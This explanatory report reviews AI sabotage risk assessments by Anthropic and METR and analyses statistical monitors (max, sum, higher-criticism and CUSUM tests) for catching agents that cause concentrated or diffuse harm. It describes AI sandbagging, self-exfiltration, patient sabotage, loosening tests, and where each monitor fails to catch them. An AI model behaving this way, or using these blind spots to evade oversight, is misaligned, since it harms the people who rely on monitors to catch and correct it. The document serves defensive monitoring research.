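The August report divides threats into irreversible threats, diffuse sandbagging and other reversible threats. For each category, Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. These claims cover misalignment that Anthropic already knows about or that appears only in particular contexts. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had dangerous tendencies across a broad range of situations and Anthropic did not know about them.

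According to Mowshowitz's summary, the argument for reversible threats is that a model would have to think about the harmful act so much before succeeding that someone would catch it at least once. For irreversible threats, Anthropic concentrates on a model that copies itself out of the company or runs an unmonitored copy inside it. Anthropic devotes about six pages to the claim about other reversible threats and less than one to the claim about sandbagging.

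Mowshowitz agrees that monitors would probably catch conscious sandbagging over time, but he doubts that they would catch underperformance caused by a lack of motivation. He thinks this already happens to some extent, though its effects are unlikely to be a serious problem yet. His objection fits with Anthropic's own warning in February that a model might underperform without reasoning about it. It also shows that sandbagging is hard to define, because a model that puts less effort into some subjects may have no plan to deceive anyone, yet the research suffers just as much.

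Anthropic calculates each kind of risk as a product of three factors:

risk = P × H × U

P is the probability that the dangerous behaviour exists, H is the harm expected from it, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition, but one wrong assumption can distort more than one of its factors. Anthropic's estimates of both P and U depend on its claim that models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. For example, if Anthropic estimated P at 1% and U at 10%, PU would be 0.1%. But if models turned out to hide things well, P might really be 10% and U 90%, making PU 9%, ninety times the estimate. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its analysis that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

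### What METR accepts

METR has reviewed several of these reports. It agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) also accepted that the risk was very low but not negligible, but called several supporting subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

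Weeks of public use provide good evidence against only some threats. If a model often tried to break into its users' systems, someone would probably have noticed. But doing safety research a little worse than it could would produce no incident to report, even after a year, and most users don't give it safety research to do. METR's additional evidence therefore does little to rule out this kind of underperformance, which is the threat for which Anthropic's monitoring is weakest.

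Public use also provides little evidence about a patient saboteur. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that a model might try to avoid getting caught by doing nothing harmful for many months or acting only where nobody would notice. The company considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect to see some failures before a model became that careful.

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions during the publication process. A review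 based only on the report can find flaws in its argument, but it cannot establish how often the monitors miss something.

### What other developers publish

Outsiders have less information about other companies. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about offline monitoring, in which a monitor reads an agent's work after the fact. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently reported. This would be impressive if employees noticed subtle misbehaviour, but if they report only obvious cases, it shows only that the monitor catches those too. The comparison is especially uninformative about sandbagging, which employees might easily mistake for an ordinary failure.

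*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, warns that dangerous goals could spread between copies of a model while people are using it. It finds that Anthropic is the only company to have explicitly discussed this risk, in its Mythos report. Such spread would undermine the argument that frequent misbehaviour requires a motive that testers should already have found. A motive that arose in one unusual run could reach thousands of others through shared files or messages, turning a rare failure into a diffuse threat without appearing in any test before release.

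In its February report, Anthropic partly answers this by arguing that copies of Opus 4.6 would have to pass such information on in plain text, through channels that employees or automatic monitors can read. Anthropic thinks that at least one person would probably come across the information if it reached hundreds of copies over a few days, and that most routes to catastrophe would take at least that long to become irreversible. This argument is more convincing for a detailed plan, which would look strange in a shared file, than for a short note discouraging effort on one kind of research.

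## Should a monitor judge each step or the whole run?

A note that discourages effort on one kind of research could make thousands of later steps slightly worse without making any of them look alarming. A monitor that judged each step separately would pass them all, although their suspicion scores might be higher on average than for honest work. Whether overseers would notice depends on how they combine the scores and how well they know what honest work looks like.

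Suppose a monitor gives each of the billing agent's 400 steps a suspicion score. When the agent works honestly, the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harm raises the scores of the steps it affects. The company accepts false alarms in 1% of honest runs.

### One high score or 400 slightly raised ones

The highest-score test raises an alarm if any step scores above a threshold. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, an honest step may cross the threshold only once in 40,000 times, so the threshold must be about 4.06. The sum test adds up all the scores. In honest runs, the sum has a standard deviation of √400, or 20, and exceeds 46.5 only 1% of the time.

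If the agent sends one payment to the wrong account, and this raises that step's score by 5, the highest-score test catches about 83% of such runs. The sum also rises by 5, but that is only a quarter of its standard deviation, so the sum test catches about 2% of these runs, hardly more than the 1% of honest runs it flags.

The results reverse if the agent does all its work slightly badly, raising every score by 0.25. The sum rises by 100, or five standard deviations, so the sum test catches over 99% of runs. The highest-score test catches about 3%, because a step still has to reach 4.06 almost entirely by luck.

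Longer runs make a single bad step harder to detect and diffuse harm easier to detect. With 4,000 steps, the threshold for the highest score has to rise to about 4.57, and detection of the bad step falls to 67%. The sum test would catch only 57% of runs with diffuse harm after 100 steps, but nearly all of them after 400, because the harm adds to the sum in proportion to the number of steps n, while the random variation grows only as √n.

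The company can run both tests and allow each false alarms in 0.5% of runs. The thresholds rise only a little, to about 4.21 for the highest score and 51.5 for the sum. The highest-score test still catches about 78% of runs with the one bad step, and the sum test catches 99% of runs with the diffuse harm. Detection of the single bad step falls by about five percentage points, but the company no longer has to guess which kind of harm to expect.

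| Steps affected | Rise in each score | Highest score alone (1%) | Sum alone (1%) | Either test (0.5% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 83% | 2% | 79% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 47% | 14% | 41% |
| 50 | 1.5 | 24% | 92% | 89% |
| 400 | 0.25 | 3% | over 99% | 99% |

Li and Fithian (2020), in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals*, recommend a similar combination, but with the sum of the squared scores. Squaring makes sense when an effect could push scores up or down. If harm can only raise them, squaring discards useful information, and a monitor using squared scores would catch the diffuse harm in only about 8% of runs.

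### Signals of intermediate rarity

Ten bad steps, each with its score raised by 2.5, are hard to detect with either test. They are too few to move the sum much, and each is unlikely to reach 4.06. A better test here raises an alarm if at least four steps score above 2.9. Honest runs average 0.75 such steps and have four or more only 0.7% of the time, while runs with the ten bad steps have four or more about 64% of the time.

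To choose those cutoffs, the company would have to know roughly how many bad steps to expect and how suspicious they would look. The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out how strong a signal has to be before any test can find it. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) showed that a single test can reach this limit even when no one knows how rare the signal is.

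Suppose n^(1−β) of the n steps are bad, and each bad step's score is higher by √(2r ln n). A larger β means rarer harm, and a larger r means a stronger signal. In a run of 400 steps, β = 1/2 corresponds to 20 bad steps, β = 3/4 to four or five, and β = 1 to a single one. The detection boundary is the value of r at which detection becomes possible:

ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

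Above the boundary, the best test's false-alarm and miss rates both approach zero as n grows. Below it, every test ends up no better than guessing.

The highest-score test needs r to exceed (1 − √(1 − β))² over the whole range, so it is optimal when β is 3/4 or more (up to about four bad steps in 400) but needs a stronger signal than necessary when the harm is more common. Tests based on sums do best when β is below 1/2 (more than about 20 bad steps in 400). Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives*, found the same three ranges in the more general problem of testing whether any of many variables affects an outcome.

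The square root of n matters because the sum of the scores from n honest steps typically varies by about √n. If far fewer than √n steps are bad, they can shift the sum noticeably only if their scores are high enough for the highest-score test to find them anyway.

Donoho and Jin's test, higher criticism, takes its name from a story by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a young psychologist is proud of getting 11 significant results from 250 tests at the 5% level, and a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism compares the actual number of significant results with the number expected by chance at every possible cutoff, and keeps the most surprising excess.

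To use it, the company turns each score into a p-value, the probability that an honest step would score at least as high, and sorts these from lowest to highest. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest, the test statistic is

HC = maximum over i of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

Higher criticism is based on the number of scores above a cutoff minus the number expected from honest work, measured in standard deviations. For example, if four scores are above 2.9 and honest work would produce 0.75 on average, the value is about 3.8. As n grows, higher criticism detects everything above the boundary for β between 1/2 and 1, and nobody has to specify β or r. In *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, Cai and Wu (2012) proved that this holds for many distributions besides the normal.

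With 400 steps, the advantage is much smaller. Donoho and Jin point out that the lowest p-value alone can make the statistic very large even in honest data. The probability that it pushes the statistic above t is about 1/t², so a 1% false alarm rate requires a threshold of about 10. Four scores above 2.9 would leave the statistic well below that threshold, but a single score slightly above 4.06 would trigger an alarm, so the test behaves much like the highest-score test.

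Donoho and Jin suggest a modified version of higher criticism that ignores cutoffs with a p-value below 1/n (here, those above 2.81). It is better at finding groups of moderately high scores, but Li and Fithian show that it has almost no power when the evidence is in one or two extreme scores. Higher criticism can also need enormous samples near the boundary. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples, with β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, the expected signal is only 2.3 even with ten billion scores, but the statistic typically reaches about 2.5 without any signal.

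The boundary also assumes that every bad step raises the score by the same amount. Li and Fithian let the increase vary and found that the highest-score test is then optimal for all β above 1/2, as long as the distribution of increases has tails at least as heavy as the normal distribution's. This is because a few of the bad steps will stand out far more than the rest, and finding one of them is enough. In simulations with 50,000 scores, their combination of two tests did about as well as higher criticism or better at every rarity they tried. The pair of tests is therefore a sensible default for a run of 400 steps, and reviewers can see at once which step set off the highest-score test.

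Reviewers can also use higher criticism to decide where to look. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) used it to find articles in which a person had changed a few sentences of AI-written text, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*. They gave each sentence a higher score the worse a language model predicted it, combined the scores, and listed every sentence above the cutoff where the excess of high scores was most surprising. For heavily edited articles, they suggest Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values and works best with many faint signals.

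### Long prompts and short bursts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report the same trade-off at Google DeepMind. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the hardest cases, the prompt contained a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary code.

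A probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests. Another probe, which used an average weighted toward the tokens that seemed most relevant, missed 88% but raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. When a probe trained in the same way used the highest-scoring tokens instead, it missed none of the harmful requests but flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

Some of these errors occur because Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on short prompts. A highest-score threshold has to rise with length, because each additional step is another chance for a false alarm. The threshold of 4.06 produces false alarms in 1% of 400-step runs, but in almost 10% of 4,000-step runs. An average-score threshold can miss harm in long prompts, because one harmful passage raises the average less as the prompt gets longer. A monitor used on both short and long runs therefore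 needs thresholds that depend on length.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. It missed 3% of the long harmful prompts and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already used a simpler version, which takes the highest unweighted average over a moving window.

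Averaging scores over a window of steps helps because harmful steps tend to be consecutive. If the billing agent's ten bad steps are consecutive, their average score rises by 2.5, while the average score of ten honest steps has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A test on the highest ten-step average would catch almost every such run, compared with 47% for a test on the highest single score. The window loses this advantage if the ten bad steps are scattered across the run.

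Windows can also reduce false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that many probes react to individual alarming words and flag harmless conversations, such as discussions of game strategy. A billing agent might set off such a probe by deleting a test account, even if the previous step explains why.

### When the honest baseline is uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the company knows exactly how honest scores behave. In practice, the average honest score will differ from job to job. For example, a monitor might give slightly higher scores to any code that moves money. Suppose the job shifts the score of every step in a run by the same unknown amount, which varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.25.

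If the company keeps its threshold of 46.5, the sum test now raises an alarm in about 32% of honest runs. Over 400 steps, an error of 0.25 per step adds up to 100, five times the random variation of 20. To get back to 1% false alarms, the company has to raise the threshold to about 237. The sum test then catches the diffuse harm in only about 9% of runs, down from over 99%.

Longer runs do not help. If b is the standard deviation of the shared error and μ is the amount by which harm raises each score, the sum test depends on the ratio

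nμ / √(n + n²b²)

As n grows, the n²b² term dominates, and the ratio approaches μ/b. Here both are 0.25, so the ratio never exceeds 1 and detection never exceeds about 9%, even in a million-step run. To catch 80% of 400-step runs with the diffuse harm, the company would need to know the honest average to within about 0.06 (one standard deviation).

Radio engineers call this kind of limit an SNR wall, after the signal-to-noise ratio. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) explains that when the noise level is uncertain, signals below a certain strength can't be detected reliably, however long the detector observes them. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies the idea to brain signals, gives the wall as ρ − 1/ρ, where ρ is the factor by which the noise power might be off. If the noise power is uncertain by 5% either way, a signal with less than about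 a tenth of the noise's power can't be detected reliably.

The highest-score test suffers much less from a shared error. Its threshold rises to about 4.18, and it still catches 79% of runs with the one bad step. But it is sensitive to errors in the spread of the honest scores. *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) analyses gene-expression data in which scores that should in theory have had a standard deviation of 1 had one of about 1.33. The same error here would raise the false-alarm rate on honest runs from 1% to 37% for the highest-score test and to 4% for the sum test.

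Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution is especially risky when setting the highest-score threshold, because real scores may include many more extreme values than that distribution predicts. The company could instead set the threshold from past honest runs, but a score that should occur once in 40,000 honest steps turns up only once in 100 runs. The company would need many hundreds of runs, all of them honest, for a good estimate.

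They would also have to resemble the run under review. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Several such detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, but people writing in a second language often use it too. Detectors built for essays from a graduate admissions exam did far better and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Schnell concludes that there is no single distribution of human writing to compare with.

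There is probably no single distribution of honest agent work either, but overseers can compare each step with similar steps. Kashtan and Kipnis compare each sentence only with AI-written sentences of the same length, because longer sentences are easier to predict. The billing company could compare test changes with other test changes, and database commands with other database commands. This reduces b if the type of step explains much of the variation. Collecting more honest runs of every kind would not reduce b, because it improves the estimate of the overall average without showing how far this particular job departs from it.

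### Learning the baseline from the run itself

If most steps in a run are honest, their scores can serve as the baseline. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed this for studies that test thousands of genes at once, where theory often predicts the wrong distribution for genes with no effect. His method fits a normal curve to the central peak of the scores. According to *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (2008), one version gives nearly unbiased estimates if at least 90% of the cases have no effect.

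*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) shows when a monitor can learn the honest average from n normally distributed scores, without any assumptions about the size of the shifts. It can do so if the number of shifted scores is below n/2 by a margin that grows faster than √n. If more than half the scores have shifted, the scores alone are not enough to identify the honest group.

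Suppose the agent works honestly for 200 steps and then does everything slightly worse, raising each later score by 0.5. The total rise is 100, as in the earlier example. But the company can now subtract the first half's average score from the second half's, which cancels the shared error. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the company would catch over 99% of such runs instead of about 9%.

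In practice, the company would not know where to divide the run, and would often want an alarm before the run ends. Honest work can also differ between the two halves, for example if the agent first reads code and then edits it. If the agent underperforms throughout, there is no honest part to compare with, so a steady shortfall looks exactly like a slightly higher baseline.

### Why correlated scores have a similar effect

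A shared error makes the scores within a run correlated, because they all tend to be high or low together. An error with a standard deviation of 0.25 produces a correlation of only about 0.06 between any two steps. That is easy to overlook, but 400 steps form almost 80,000 pairs, and each pair adds to the variance of the sum. If every score has a variance of 1 and every pair has correlation γ (gamma), the variance of the sum is

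n + n(n − 1)γ

A monitor's scores for different steps could be correlated if it reads the same task description before scoring each step, or if the agent's unusual programming style affects the scores throughout the run. If the correlation between any two steps' scores is γ = 0.01, the sum of 400 scores has a variance of about 2,000 instead of 400. After the company adjusts its threshold, the sum test catches the diffuse harm in about 46% of runs.

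*Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation* (Kotekal and Gao, 2021) shows that the problem extends beyond the sum test. It measures a signal by the total of the squared shifts. If nearly every score may have shifted and γ is moderate, any test needs this total to be of order γn. When every step shifts by μ, the total is nμ², which also grows in proportion to n. The length of the run therefore cancels out, and detection depends on whether μ² is large compared with γ. This kind of correlation does not make rare signals harder to find, and when it is strong it makes them easier to find, because the honest steps reveal the shared error.

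Correlation between neighbouring steps is less serious. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for adjacent steps, 0.25 for steps two apart, and so on. The sum test catches the diffuse harm in about 71% of 400-step runs and about 96% of 800-step runs. A longer run helps because distant steps still provide nearly independent evidence.

Li and Fithian warn that higher criticism can raise far too many false alarms even with very slight correlations, whereas a highest-score test can stay within its intended false alarm rate under any correlation. Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the higher criticism threshold on complete documents known to be unedited. Overseers can do the same with complete honest runs, which contain whatever correlation is normal.

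Adding more runs can help even when making each run longer cannot. If the shared error differs from run to run, it averages out, and the company would detect a diffuse harm present in all of 25 runs more than 99% of the time. But if the error is the same in every run, perhaps because the company set the baseline with an older agent whose code looked different, 25 runs are no better than one very long run, and detection stays at about 9%.

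### Steps that are suspicious only together

All these tests assume that bad steps score higher than harmless ones, at least on average. But the three steps behind the billing agent's rounding error (reading the specification, writing the function and loosening the test) might each get an ordinary score, and then no way of combining the scores would reveal the problem.

A monitor could instead score groups of steps. A run of 400 steps contains about 10.6 million groups of three. If the scores of honest groups are also normal, a threshold of about 6 keeps false alarms to 1% of runs, compared with 4.06 for single steps. The higher threshold is only a modest drawback if the contradiction is clear to anyone who reads the three steps side by side. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle, since the monitor would have to read 10.6 million groups for every run.

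A method that takes less compute is to keep the strongest sign of each kind of problem and judge these signs together at the end. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) does this to detect false statements in AI-written answers. Its detector computes many features for each token, takes the highest value of each feature anywhere in the answer, and combines these values into one score. In the billing run, one feature might respond to the changed rounding and another to the loosened tests. Both edits would then count toward the score, but the score would not show whether they concerned the same calculation.

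Many monitors read the whole run. The ones in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) write out their reasoning about a run and then give it a single suspicion score from 1 to 10. In principle, such a monitor can connect step 62 with step 305 in one pass, although how well real models do this over long runs is a separate question. Its scores still need to be compared with those for honest runs of the same kind of job. If it gives honest billing jobs a 6 and honest website jobs a 3, one threshold for both will flag too many honest billing jobs or miss too many threats in website jobs.

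## How soon can slowly accumulating harm be noticed?

Most of the tests so far produce a result only when the run is over. If the billing agent starts rounding invoices wrongly at ten in the morning, the company would rather find out before the run ends. A sequential test updates the evidence after every step and can raise an alarm at any time.

*Sequential Analysis* (Tartakovsky, Nikiforov and Basseville, 2014) traces sequential tests to Walter Shewhart's work on industrial quality control, which began in the 1920s, and to Abraham Wald's 1947 book, which showed how to test a hypothesis while the data are still arriving. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which is well suited to detecting small, lasting shifts.

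### Wald's test

Suppose again that honest scores are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of a run: either the agent is honest throughout, or harm has raised every score by δ since the first step. After each step with score xₜ, the monitor adds

δ(xₜ − δ/2)

to a running total. This amount is the logarithm of how much likelier the score is under the second explanation than under the first. The test raises an alarm if the total goes above ln((1 − β)/α), and clears the run if it falls below ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and β the accepted chance of a miss.

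If the company accepts a 1% rate for each type of error, the limits are about +4.6 and −4.6. When a diffuse harm raises every score by 0.25, the test needs about 145 steps on average. A test with a fixed number of steps would need about 346 for the same error rates, because it can't stop early even when the first hundred steps provide enough evidence.

Wald's test only covers harm that starts at the first step. It would usually clear an honest agent after one or two hundred steps and then stop, so if the agent turned harmful at step 300, no test would be running.

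### Page's test

CUSUM solves this by starting Wald's test afresh each time the evidence for harm runs out. The rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

- k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step, so that the sum drifts down during honest work. The best allowance for detecting a shift of δ is δ/2.
- The zero stops good work from earning credit. Without it, an agent could behave well for 300 steps and then do a good deal of harm before the sum got back to where it started.
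- h sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through a simulated series in which the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth value onwards. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the first twelve steps look like this:

| Step | Score xₜ | Sum Sₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
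| 4 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | −0.95 | 0.68 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.99 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.92 |

At step 8, for example, the sum is 0.15 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.60. The alarm comes at step 12, the fifth step after the change. Step 4, before the change, has the highest score in the series, so no threshold on single scores could have flagged the bad steps without also flagging step 4.

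Reviewers can also use the sum to decide where to start reading. Bourazas (2026), in the course *Statistical Process Control*, estimates that a shift began just after the sum was last zero. Here that would be step 2, six steps too early, because the sum never quite returned to zero before the real change. Reviewers who started there would read some honest steps but miss none of the bad ones.

### CUSUM against a fixed threshold

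The usual way to compare such tests is by average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. The textbook chapter gives these figures for a threshold of three standard deviations on single values and for a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, both watching for shifts in either direction:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Fixed threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
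| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as a fixed threshold does, with fewer false alarms. A fixed threshold detects large shifts sooner, but by less than one step.

That last comparison overstates how well CUSUM defends against concentrated threats, because it assumes that the large shift lasts. If a single step scores 5 and the agent then goes back to honest work, the CUSUM in the table rises by only 4.5, which is not enough to trigger an alarm by itself, and then falls back towards zero. The fixed threshold catches that step at once. Factories often run both tests together, and overseers of agents have the same reason to do so.

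One false alarm every 400 steps or so would be too many for the billing company, since that is about one per run. To keep false alarms to 1% of 400-step runs, it needs a mean of about 40,000 steps between them. At that rate, a fixed threshold takes about 14,000 steps on average to detect a lasting rise of 0.25. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 takes about 1,080 steps, and one tuned to that rise, with k = 0.125, takes about 196.

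Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009) explain in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that, among all tests with the same mean time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest average delay when the change comes at the worst moment. This holds if the scores are independent and the test is tuned to the true shift. The Shiryaev-Roberts test is faster when the change comes long after monitoring began, but the difference is small except for very faint shifts. For a shift of 0.5 and 10,000 steps between false alarms, Shiryaev-Roberts takes 44.9 steps and CUSUM takes 45.5.

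### The delay, and the harm done meanwhile

If γ (gamma) is the mean number of steps between false alarms, the average detection delay for a shift of δ is roughly

2 ln(γ)/δ²

The formula follows because each harmful step adds δ²/2 on average to Wald's running total, and the alarm threshold has to be about ln(γ) to keep false alarms rare enough. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only a fixed number of steps to the delay, while halving the shift quadruples the delay.

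The formula is reliable only when γδ² is very large. An approximation for run lengths by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas teaches, leads to a closer one: 2[ln(γδ²/2) − 1]/δ². With 10,000 steps between false alarms, the two formulas compare as follows with the delays that Moustakides and colleagues computed:

| Shift δ | Computed delay | 2 ln(γ)/δ² | Closer formula |
|---|---|---|---|
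| 1 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 74 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 1,842 | 582 |
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 184,207 | Does not apply |

In the last row, the real delay is more than half the time between false alarms, so an alarm at that point is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

What matters to the company is the delay multiplied by the harm per step. Suppose a step that loses $400 raises the score by 0.5, and smaller losses raise it in proportion. If the harm per step halves, so does the shift, and the simple formula then gives four times the delay and twice the total loss. Siegmund's approximation gives a gentler increase. With 40,000 steps between false alarms and a test tuned to each shift, the losses would be:

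| Loss per step | Rise in score | Average delay in steps | Loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.5 | 60 | $24,000 |
| $200 | 0.25 | 196 | $39,000 |
| $100 | 0.125 | 610 | $61,000 |
| $50 | 0.0625 | 1,760 | $88,000 |
| $25 | 0.03125 | 4,520 | $113,000 |

The slowest agent in the table does the most damage, and it exceeds the company's $100,000 limit before the average alarm time. The delays in the bottom three rows are longer than a 400-step run, so the monitor would have to carry the sum over from one run to the next. If the sum were reset after each run, an agent could continue indefinitely with little risk of setting off the alarm.

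A sequential test limits total harm only if something else limits the harm each step can do. The test cannot raise an alarm before the first harmful step, so a single payment of $2 million is gone however sensitive the test is. Suspicion also may not rise in proportion to harm. A $10,000 error in a payment file may look no stranger than a $10 one. If the company can count on suspicion rising by only 0.25, whatever the loss, it has to expect 196 bad steps before the alarm. To keep the average loss under $100,000, it needs to cap the loss from any step at about $510, for example with a payment limit that the agent cannot change. The cap should be even lower, because 196 is an average and many alarms will come later.

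### What happened when nuclear accountants compared the tests

The same conflict arose in nuclear safeguards forty years ago. At the end of each balance period, a plant compares the material it should have (the opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out) with the stock it measures. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is zero apart from measurement errors if nobody has taken anything. In near-real-time accounting, the plant does this every few days or weeks, so inspectors can look for both abrupt and protracted diversion as the figures arrive.

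Checking material balances more often doesn't automatically make small losses easier to find. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) explain in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence* that if a thief spreads a loss in the way that is hardest to detect, the most sensitive test uses only the total for the whole period and ignores the balances in between. That test gives no answer until the period ends. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise concludes that inspectors cannot have the most sensitive and the most timely detection at once.

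Avenhaus and colleagues compared six tests on a simulated reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant closed a plutonium balance every five working days, for 60 periods. The standard deviation was 4 kg for a single balance and 154 kg for the total over all 60, which is about 19 times the 8 kg that might be enough for a bomb. Nearly all of the 154 kg came from instruments that nobody recalibrated, so the same bias entered every balance. With recalibration after each period and no lasting bias in the stock measurements, the figure would have been about 21 kg.

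One of the six tests served as a benchmark, because it requires knowing the loss pattern in advance. Two others used the raw balances. One was a running total with a threshold for each period, and the other was a CUSUM. The remaining three used residuals, the differences between each balance and the value predicted from earlier balances. These were a threshold on each residual, a CUSUM in both directions, and a "power-one" test, whose threshold rises over time. The rising threshold limits the chance of a false alarm even if the test runs forever, but the test is still certain to detect a constant loss eventually.

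Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the 60 periods. The detection probabilities for some of the loss patterns were:

| Loss | Running total, raw | CUSUM, raw | Single residuals | CUSUM, residuals | Power-one, residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods (10–15 and 35–40) | 9% | 9% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 50 kg in eight separate periods (every fifth from the 11th) | 6% | 9% | 62% | 95% | 81% |
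| 50 kg over 40 periods (11–50) | 7% | 9% | 25% | 96% | 89% |
| 50 kg over all 60, almost evenly | 9% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 500 kg over all 60, almost evenly | 90% | 94% | 22% | 26% | 50% |

No test was best for every pattern of loss. The CUSUM on residuals was the best overall for losses that started or stopped during the period, but when 50 kg disappeared evenly over the whole period, it raised an alarm no more often than it would with no loss. A steady loss of 0.8 kg per balance looks exactly like an instrument bias of 0.8 kg, so subtracting the bias also removes the loss. The raw tests keep both the loss and the bias, so they became useful only when hundreds of kilograms were missing.

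The CUSUM test on residuals was also slow to detect gradual loss. When 50 kg went missing in two blocks, the first starting in period 10, the test raised its alarm in period 14 on average. When the loss ran from period 1 to period 40, the average alarm came around period 50, after the theft had stopped. The test had treated the loss as normal and reacted when it ended, so it would probably have missed a theft that never stopped.

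Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running two tests, one on the cumulative sum of the raw balances and one on the residuals. They advise against running every available test at once, because that would produce too many false alarms. With two tests, dividing the accepted false alarm rate between them is enough to limit false alarms.

At Los Alamos, Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues tried a more thorough search in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* (1982). They applied Wald's test to every unbroken stretch of balances, from single periods to the whole sequence, which makes 325 tests for 25 balances. Because the stretches overlap so much, false alarms rise less than the number of tests suggests, and they used simulations to set a threshold that held the overall false-alarm rate to 5%.

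In a simple simulated process, this search caught 53% of abrupt losses of about three times the standard deviation of one balance. An inspector who knew which period to check would have caught about 92%, and one who tested only the 25-period total about 7%. Not knowing when the loss happened therefore reduces detection substantially, but much less than testing only the total does.

### From plutonium to suspicion scores

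The recommendation to pair two tests also applies to agents, as does the limitation that the tests miss a shortfall present from the start. To find such a shortfall, overseers need to compare the agent with a standard from outside its own record, like recalibrating a scale against a known weight.

Correlated scores also cause problems in both settings. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed to run for 200 observations between false alarms. If each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, it runs for only 38. The standard remedy here too is to use residuals, but this weakens any steady signal.

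Much of the nuclear accountants' confidence, however, rests on information that overseers of agents lack. Avenhaus and colleagues could calculate the error of every balance from the known precision of each instrument, such as 1% for a batch entering the plant. Even in nuclear accounting, the estimated errors can themselves be uncertain, a problem Burr and Hamada (2013) studied in *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*. A monitor's scores have no specified precision, and if the baseline for honest work is set slightly too low, a CUSUM will climb even when the agent is honest.

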